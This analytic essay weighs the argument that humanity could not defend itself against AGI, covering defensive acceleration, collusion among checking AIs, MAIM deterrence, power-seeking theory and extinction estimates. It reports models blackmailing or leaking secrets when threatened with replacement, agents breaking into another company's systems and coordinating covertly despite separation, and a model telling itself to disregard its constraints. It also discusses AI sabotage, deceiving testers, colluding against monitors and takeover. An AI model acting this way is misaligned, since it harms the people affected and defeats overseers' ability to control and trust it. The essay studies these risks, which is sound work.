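Biological attacks are harder to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a pathogen keeps replicating while people develop a treatment, and that many viruses still have no cure. If infections double every three days and a vaccine takes sixty days to design, make and deliver, infections could grow about a millionfold in that time. An AI system might design the vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to produce it and people would have to receive it.

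Buterin would therefore install defences that work before anyone has identified the pathogen. He suggests better ventilation, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the air, tests that show within hours whether someone is infected, and ways to strengthen the immune system. These are part of a wider programme he calls defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that favour defence and spreading them widely.

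He gives rough figures for how much each would reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, rapid warning to a third of what remained, and a modest immune boost by a further factor of 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. If the measures cut that by a factor of 18, each case would infect between 0.67 and 1 others, so an outbreak would shrink or stay level. The factor of 18 is a guess, and Buterin's overall range is 10 to 20. At a factor of 10, each case would still infect between 1.2 and 1.8 people. The measures also depend on one another. If an attacker disabled the warning system, the factor would fall from 18 to 6, and measles would spread again.

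Buterin made these proposals in reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030, mainly with engineered diseases. Buterin objects that the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everybody else's defences hardly change, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors and air filters in buildings.

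He doesn't promise that people would win such a war, but he thinks a high chance of an attack at least partly failing would be enough, since it would give a system that already held a powerful position a reason not to attack. He says his defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not control the local authorities responsible for security, could not disable everyone's computers at once, and could not talk people out of defending themselves. He wants everyone to have a loyal AI running on their own device to warn them of manipulation. He would start with politicians, officials and programmers, because there are few of them and their decisions matter most.

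Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than his scenario and that a rival AI on humanity's side could foil any particular method of attack. But he doubts that such a rival would exist. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late, so people cannot have a loyal AI on every phone. People would also ask the most capable systems to invent defences such as filters and vaccines, and a misaligned system could neglect the ones that would stop it.

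Tom Davidson, who had reviewed the research on principals and agents, answered that people might notice this neglect. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts suggested an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could retrain the AI. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could similarly list reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining too much power, and that OpenAI has probably adopted few of them, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that a company has far more leverage over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be true if the company's whole staff distrusted the AI, but he was imagining a company whose leaders trusted it.

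Davidson's test is good, and it is cheap enough for developers to use now. Its weakness is that someone has to act on an ambiguous result. OpenAI's staff, for example, let their test continue after the first alert in June 2026.

Yudkowsky raised a more practical difficulty in the same discussion. He asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. One missing product doesn't show that all defences will arrive late. But it fits the common pattern in which people pay for protection after the first disaster, which is dangerous if humanity might not survive that disaster.

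Kokotajlo also questions Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over hunting down attackers. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is impractical. He thinks superintelligence is similar, in that weaker systems might be misaligned without disaster but the most powerful ones must be aligned.

### Systems that check one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that no single AI system has to be trustworthy. He made this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) and adapted it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. Drexler would divide important work among many systems, much as large organisations do. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would choose a plan with the help of competing advisers, specialised agents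 would carry out the steps, and other systems would monitor the results.

The obvious worry is that the systems would collude, with the critics approving plans that they knew to be harmful. Drexler treats this as a question about circumstances, and lists those that make collusion easier or harder:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part |
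| It can succeed even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories and goals differ or conflict |
| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see what the others did | Each decision is separate and hard for others to observe |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge |

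He says that the arrangements in the right-hand column are practical and that developers often have other reasons to choose them. For example, a company that wants reliable answers will use several critics anyway.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose control of the world is worth 1 to each system, n systems would share it equally, and the plot fails if any of them reports it. If each of the others keeps quiet with probability q, the expected value of joining is:

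(1/n) × q^(n−1)

If q is 90%, joining the plot is worth 0.45 to each system when there are two, but only about 0.007 when there are twenty. With twenty, people could make reporting the plot the better choice by offering a system a very small reward, provided that it believed the offer.

If the twenty systems are instead copies with the same goal, joining is worth nearly 1. They have nothing to divide, since they all want the same outcome, and each can predict that the others will keep quiet because it would keep quiet itself. Diversity is therefore probably the most important of Drexler's conditions, but it is doubtful in practice. The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, argued that even hundreds of leading companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Buying models from different suppliers is therefore not enough to ensure this deeper kind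 of diversity.

Limits on communication between AI systems are also hard to maintain. The agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated through an improvised message board, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

Finnveden thinks that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the proceeds, even if their goals differed, since each would rather have a share than be switched off. Another commenter suggested that one of them might instead side with humanity against the others if people offered it most of the universe's resources. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither check nor enforce such a bargain. The system could break the agreement once it no longer needed them, and any tool it gave them for checking its promises might be faulty.

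Ruthenis's objection is strong when AI systems are so far ahead that people cannot understand or punish them. It is weaker for systems near human level, which people can still test separately, reward and shut down. Drexler's proposal is most useful while systems are near that level, when checked but untrusted systems could help harden software and look for faults in their successors. Whether it keeps working after that depends on whether people use the time to make the systems different from one another.

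### One developer too far ahead

Buterin and his critics agree that defence becomes unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. How far is too far depends on the speed of progress. If a capability doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead has an advantage of:

2^(L/T)

The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rivals can. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 64 times as long. Buterin told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the ratio between leader and follower stays constant under ordinary exponential growth but increases when growth is faster than exponential. In his worst case, the leader finds one large improvement and uses it to find all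 the others first.

Kokotajlo thinks that during an intelligence explosion, defenders six months behind the leading company would probably be too far behind to respond. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI, but he expects the extra work of making its AI trustworthy to set that company back more than three months. Davidson thinks defenders six months behind could still respond, because a takeover would require factories and other physical infrastructure that take years to build.

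They could both be right about different kinds of attack, because much more can change in six months in software than in construction. There is also no good evidence yet of the explosion Kokotajlo has in mind, since Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the feedback was below the threshold for one.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a way to stop any country from getting too far ahead in AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other would retaliate. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear being dominated if the rival kept control of it, or destroyed if the rival lost control, so it would sabotage the project. Since every state could expect this, none would make an all-out attempt.

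The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage would be hard to prevent. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the stand-off stable, they want states to make these steps clear to one another, place large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services.

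Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, once expected people to notice a dangerous computer and turn it off. MAIM is a version of that idea in which a rival country turns it off.

The most serious objection is that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that if countries believed an AGI takeover was imminent, that belief would itself be an existential risk, because several of them have nuclear weapons and might strike first. Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, but a state watching a rival's data centre would have to judge how close a training project was to superintelligence. OpenAI was slow to recognise even an attack by its own agents. The state might strike a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long and let a dangerous one finish.

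MAIM also conflicts with defensive acceleration. It depends on data centres remaining open to sabotage, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them. Buterin wants computers to become extremely hard to attack, but the same secure software and hardware that protected a hospital could protect a rival's AI project. Deterrence works on governments that have something to lose, so it might delay the creation of a misaligned superintelligence, but it would do little against one that had already escaped its developer's control.

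A more recent RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), recommends that the United States become less vulnerable by making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A rival's lead would then be less decisive and give the United States less reason to strike first. The paper advises against both staking the country's security on winning the race to AGI and slowing progress towards it. The strategy is designed for hostile states rather than a rogue AI. Resilience would help against either, but only if the AI systems that provide it don't side with the attacker.

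## What turns defencelessness into an existential threat

According to premise (4), a system that humanity could neither contain nor resist is an existential threat. But people are often defenceless against somebody who has no wish to harm them, as a householder is against a skilled locksmith who lives nearby. Defeat can also be temporary. Japan surrendered in 1945 and was governing itself again by 1952.

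Humans' inability to defend themselves against AGI makes it an existential threat only if the harm would be permanent and either the system has a reason to act against people or somebody uses it against them.

### Intelligence, goals and power

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This is a reason not to assume that a very intelligent machine would be kind just because it understood ethics better than people do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent would make it better at losing. It might learn exactly what people mean by "good" and still not try to win, or to reduce poverty.

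Orthogonality allows harmless goals just as much as harmful ones, so it doesn't make conflict likely. The reason to expect conflict comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which argued that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues list four of these means: staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking, and keeping one's goals unchanged. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible. It would make no more clips if somebody switched it off, fewer if somebody set it to making staples, and more if it had more metal. As Gulf News recounts, the thought experiment ends with the whole Earth turned into paper-clip factories, an outcome that doesn't require the machine to dislike people.

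Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes a narrower claim. He expects an incentive to seek power only in systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The incentive also depends on the goal, since a system that has one minute to book a flight gains nothing by taking over the airline.

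One obvious remedy is to tell the system not to take over the world. Carlsmith (2025) considers this in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he explains why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document describing how its Claude models should behave. He has some sympathy with the view that a rule against taking over is easy to write, and that the hard part is building AI that follows any rules. He also gives some weight to the King Midas worry that a system could follow its instructions exactly and still do something terrible.

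### Objections to the motive

Swoboda and colleagues found very few academic papers that argue against existential risk from AI. In one of them, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue that the usual case for the risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that AI will overtake people is about general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Orthogonality is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might never overtake people, and one with general intelligence could reconsider a goal such as making paper clips.

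Proponents can reply that instrumental intelligence is enough. A system far better than people at strategy, science and persuasion would be dangerous even if it never questioned its goals. It might also question them and decide to keep them, as people often do. This reply makes the argument consistent, but orthogonality is only the claim that high intelligence can coexist with bad goals. Carlsmith, who credits the point to the philosopher David Chalmers, notes that intelligence and good goals could be strongly correlated in practice. Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. Developers are trying to instil good goals through training, but nobody knows how well those goals will hold in much more capable systems.

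Another philosopher, David Thorstad, has criticised the inference that a system will seek power because power is useful. In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), he argues that the mathematical results supposed to establish this inference fail to do so. An agent may not pursue power even if power would make most goals easier to achieve, just as very few people rob banks even though money would help most people get what they want. An agent that does pursue power may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

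The bank robbers suggest a reply, because part of what deters them is the chance of getting caught. Suppose an AI system would gain g by taking control and lose L if it tried and failed, and that its chance of success is p. The attempt is worth making if:

p × g > (1 − p) × L

If a system would lose ten times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, its chance of success must be above 10/11, or about 91%, for an attack to be worthwhile. Against defenceless people, that chance would be close to 1, so even a small gain would be enough. The defencelessness argument therefore gives some support to the missing premise about motive, but only for a system that would gain something. If the gain is zero or negative, because the system has no use for more power or cares about the people it would harm, it has no reason to attack even when success is certain.

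Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doubts that machines would want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said evolution gave that drive to social animals such as chimpanzees and humans, whereas machines did not evolve. Stuart Russell usually answers that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even without a survival instinct, a robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Russell is right that instrumental convergence does not depend on instincts. But his example does not show how strong the reason would be, and a robot that also had the goal of following orders would let people switch it off.

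### What tests have found

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model controlled an email account and read that it was about to be replaced or that the company's goals had changed. Models from every developer sometimes did harmful things such as blackmail or leaking secrets. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave the models few other options, and said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

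More recent evidence comes from less artificial settings. Scripps News reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed new cases of misalignment, including one in which an unreleased model instructed itself to "disregard its normal constraints". In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into another company's systems because it helped them solve a test. This is close to what Omohundro predicted, since an ordinary goal led the agents to seek access and resources that nobody had authorised. But they did not appear to seek power beyond the test, and a takeover would presumably require a system to pursue a goal for months or years.

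Developers also rate the danger of their own models. In a 2025 report, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4 contributing to a later catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not negligible. Such ratings cover one model at one time and come from the company that made it. They also depend on tests, which may miss a system that behaves well because it expects to be tested. Carlsmith thinks ordinary testing would reveal many problems before a system went into use, unless the system deceived its testers. He thinks such deception is possible but requires a fairly specific kind of system, one that cares about what happens after the test.

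It is unclear how companies would respond to worse ratings. According to Prothom Alo, in 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry.

The tests make it hard to argue that AI systems do only what people intend. But they have not shown that any model has a lasting goal of disempowering people, the kind of motive the defencelessness argument depends on.

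### Misuse needs no motive in the machine

A system can also do harm because a person tells it to. Russell told AFP that for the next year or two he considers human misuse, such as a terrorist attack carried out with AI, a greater risk than AI acting by itself. Gulf News reports that Anthropic has already blocked a request for help with research intended to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful. The company said such research can lead to better vaccines as well as a more dangerous virus, so it can be hard to tell from a request what the person intends.

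AI Impacts describes how AI might make misuse worse by reducing the number of people a plot needs. Large projects have always needed many people, which is an obstacle to anyone planning mass murder, because most people would refuse to help and some would call the police. If each member of a conspiracy has a 99% chance of keeping quiet, a plot with 100 members stays secret with a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. If AI did most of the work and only five people were needed, the probability would be 0.99^5, or about 95%. AI Impacts adds that we can infer the direction of the effect from this argument, but not its size.

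An argument from misuse doesn't need a premise about the machine's goals, but it makes extinction less likely because most terrorists and governments want some people to survive, usually themselves. Extinction would require either an attacker who is one of the very few people who want to kill everyone, or an attack that spreads much further than intended. Misuse also doesn't require AI to be more capable than humanity, and the victims may have equally good systems to defend them, so misuse is largely a separate argument for AI risk.

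Misuse could more easily mean a few people disempowering everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo warned in a post quoted by CBS News that if companies learn to control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history". Everyone outside the controlling group might then be as defenceless as they would be against machines acting for themselves.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

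The second addition is permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that would count as existential:

- Human extinction means that no members of the species are left.
- Irreversible collapse means that people may still be alive but have lost for good the capacity to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it, even if people remain alive and prosperous.

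A disaster that killed billions would not be existential in this sense if the survivors could rebuild a civilisation, even one unlike the old. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument for each outcome. Evidence that AI could bring down the banks or the electricity grid does not show that it could prevent people from ever rebuilding them.

Defencelessness supports a prediction of disempowerment better than one of collapse or extinction. If people cannot resist a system that has taken control, they will stay under its control for as long as the system lasts and aims to keep it. That could still be a limited time, because the system might break down, divide into rivals or depend on people who would cooperate only in return for something. Collapse requires further steps, since a system whose goals included a working economy would have no reason to ruin one. Extinction requires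 the most steps, because somebody or something would have to reach every survivor.

Carlsmith adds that disempowerment is a catastrophe only if people did not choose it. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, especially if they turn out to be conscious, but he wants people to make that decision deliberately.

### RAND's study of extinction

Researchers at RAND examined human extinction, the most demanding of these outcomes, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician were sceptical of AI doom but set their doubts aside for the study. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explained in Scientific American that they counted only the death of every human as success, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. The three threats they examined were nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.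 The climate threat involved deliberately making the planet uninhabitable, which The Sociable calls malicious geoengineering.

They found that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions until it was too late;
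- the ability to keep operating without people.

The last item matters because a first attack would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people would leave about 830,000 alive, many in remote places or in groups that had isolated themselves. To leave fewer than a thousand, it would have to kill about 99.99999%. The system would therefore have to keep hunting survivors after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed.

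The team concluded that extinction would be very hard but not impossible to cause, though its conclusion varied by route. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* presents pandemics as a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, both of which the team thought unlikely to kill everyone. Vermeer does not recommend stopping AI research, but he wants stronger safety measures.

RAND's list is useful because people can watch for the items on it. Only the third depends mainly on thinking better than people do, and the first is the motive, which the defencelessness argument leaves out. The study barely covers disempowerment, which would not require a system to reach every survivor, and the team could not examine weapons that nobody has invented. Nate Soares told Scripps News that he is worried about an AI that "can start from almost nothing and wind up with its own nukes" or something more advanced,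 not one that takes humanity's nuclear weapons. RAND's conclusion is reassuring about the near future, when a system would have to use existing technology, but much less so about a system that had built its own industry.

### Losing control without a battle

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a very different route, in which no AI system has to rebel or even disobey its owner. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human beings. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can withhold their cooperation if they are treated badly enough. If AI can do the work and fight the wars, and its owners can pay the taxes, people lose this leverage. The changes reinforce each other, because firms that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and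 public opinion.

Some historical evidence supports this. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, and pensioners have considerable political influence even though most no longer work. Legal rights and established institutions can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. However, pensioners live in societies where the police, judges and civil servants are people who expect to grow old themselves. Nobody knows whether pensioners would keep their influence if machines did those jobs.

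The permanence of disempowerment is the hardest part to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating decisions does not by itself disempower people who can still take them back. For most of the process of delegation, people would have the votes, property and physical means to reverse it. They might still fail to do so, because any country that gave work back to people would fall behind the countries that did not, though people sometimes solve coordination problems like this one.

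Gradual disempowerment does not depend on premises (1) to (3). People would become unable to resist only after they had given up their power, so defencelessness would result from disempowerment rather than cause it. Showing that humanity could win any conflict with AGI would therefore not answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which gives no reason to think that humanity would lose one.

### Multiplying the steps

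Carlsmith breaks the case for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, to estimate the same probabilities. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their estimates.

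| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build powerful systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
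| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

For Carlsmith, the total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, though they gave 1% when asked directly about all six together.

The defencelessness argument supports premise 5. A trillion dollars is about six times the damage done by Hurricane Katrina, and the question is whether people could stop a system that had done that much harm from going on to take everything. If they certainly could not, premise 5 has a probability of 1, and Carlsmith's original total becomes:

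0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.128, or about 13%

That is two and a half times as high, but still far from certain, because premises 1 to 4 may be false. A defender of the argument could add that if containment is impossible, a power-seeking system will also do great damage first, which would make premise 4 certain too. Someone impressed by AI progress since 2021 might also treat premise 1 as settled.

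| Premises treated as certain | Total with Carlsmith's figures | Total with the superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 and 5 | 19.8% | 16.7% |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 30.4% | 20.9% |

Carlsmith's original total is about 25 times the superforecasters', but if premises 4 and 5 are treated as certain, the two totals are almost the same. The superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that AI will be hard to make safe, but they expected people to stop it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether humanity could defend itself, and that question deserves the emphasis it gets in the defencelessness argument. But even if containment and resistance were both impossible, both sets of figures put the probability of catastrophe at 50% or less.

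None of these numbers is precise. Carlsmith calls his own unstable, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also lists several problems with the method. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have all come true, so they may treat connected events as unrelated and get too low an estimate. Splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the estimate too, because people dislike giving any premise a probability near 1. The six premises leave out some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, including misuse.

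Carlsmith did not adopt the superforecasters' numbers, partly because their written arguments did not persuade him and partly because their ability to forecast decades ahead is unproven. He also regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. But the low probability they gave it suggests that many thoughtful people would not call every kind of disempowerment an existential catastrophe.

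### The dispute of September 2026

Estimates like these became front-page news after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, responded with his own estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had told the BBC in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within thirty years. Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if nobody restrained the race to build superintelligent robots.

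The figures are not directly comparable because they refer to different events and periods. A 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant, would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years. Hubinger's minimum would therefore be higher than Hinton's whole range. Tegmark was talking about loss of control, which might be temporary and need not kill anyone.

Hussein Abbass, who called such percentages "absolutely unscientific", also told AFP that the situation was still controllable. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risks, told Gulf News that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water". He thinks companies like such arguments because they attract a certain kind of recruit. Other sceptics point out that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expected to sell shares to the public, and that frightening warnings make their products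 look powerful. These motives are reasons to check what the companies say, but they don't show that it is false, and they apply less to Coxon, who had just given up his job.

Heidy Khlaaf raised a deeper objection when she told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. A 10% chance of extinction is hard to falsify. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and another at 0.1%. Extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts, and survival would barely distinguish them because both forecasters thought it likely. If humanity survives to 2036, someone who had found the two equally credible should favour the second by only 53% to 47%.

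The numbers still show how worried Hubinger is, which the phrase "a serious risk" would not. Abbass's statement that the situation is controllable is also a forecast, and it is just as hard to test. But a percentage is no more credible than the reasoning behind it, and most of the September figures came with very little. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, says a credible forecast should state its assumptions and which observations would change it. Carlsmith's report largely meets the first condition.

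Scientists have investigated a claim about the end of the world before. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* reports that in 1942 physicists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reaction could not release energy faster than the air would lose it.

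Some of the proposed routes to extinction by AI can be checked in a similar way, though no single equation will settle the whole question. Russell told AFP that a future system might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, using up half would take about 15,000 years. An industry a thousand times larger could do it in about 15 years. The danger therefore depends on whether machines could build such an industry without people stopping them, and people would have years to see it happening.

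The steps before a catastrophe are easier to test than the catastrophe itself. Engineers estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to melt down by measuring how often pumps and valves fail and combining the results. Carlsmith's calculation has the same form, but uses guesses instead of measurements. Researchers could replace some of those guesses with data. They could study motive by recording how often models seek access or resources that nobody gave them, in ordinary use as well as in contrived tests. They could study defence by running the kind of controlled contest that would test premise (2), with trained security teams as the defenders. Eric Xing asked for something like this when he told Scripps News that policy needs a "chain of physical evidence" instead of appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence.

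Such results would carry more weight if both sides stated in advance what would change their minds. Proponents could name a success rate for defenders that would lower their estimates, and sceptics could name a failure rate that would raise theirs. Soares could still reply that a superintelligence would find some other way to win, but that is also a reason for him to be less certain, because no such tests support his view either.

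Evidence might help settle the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI risk. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their views of cause and effect, and much less in their values. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree that human extinction is unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.
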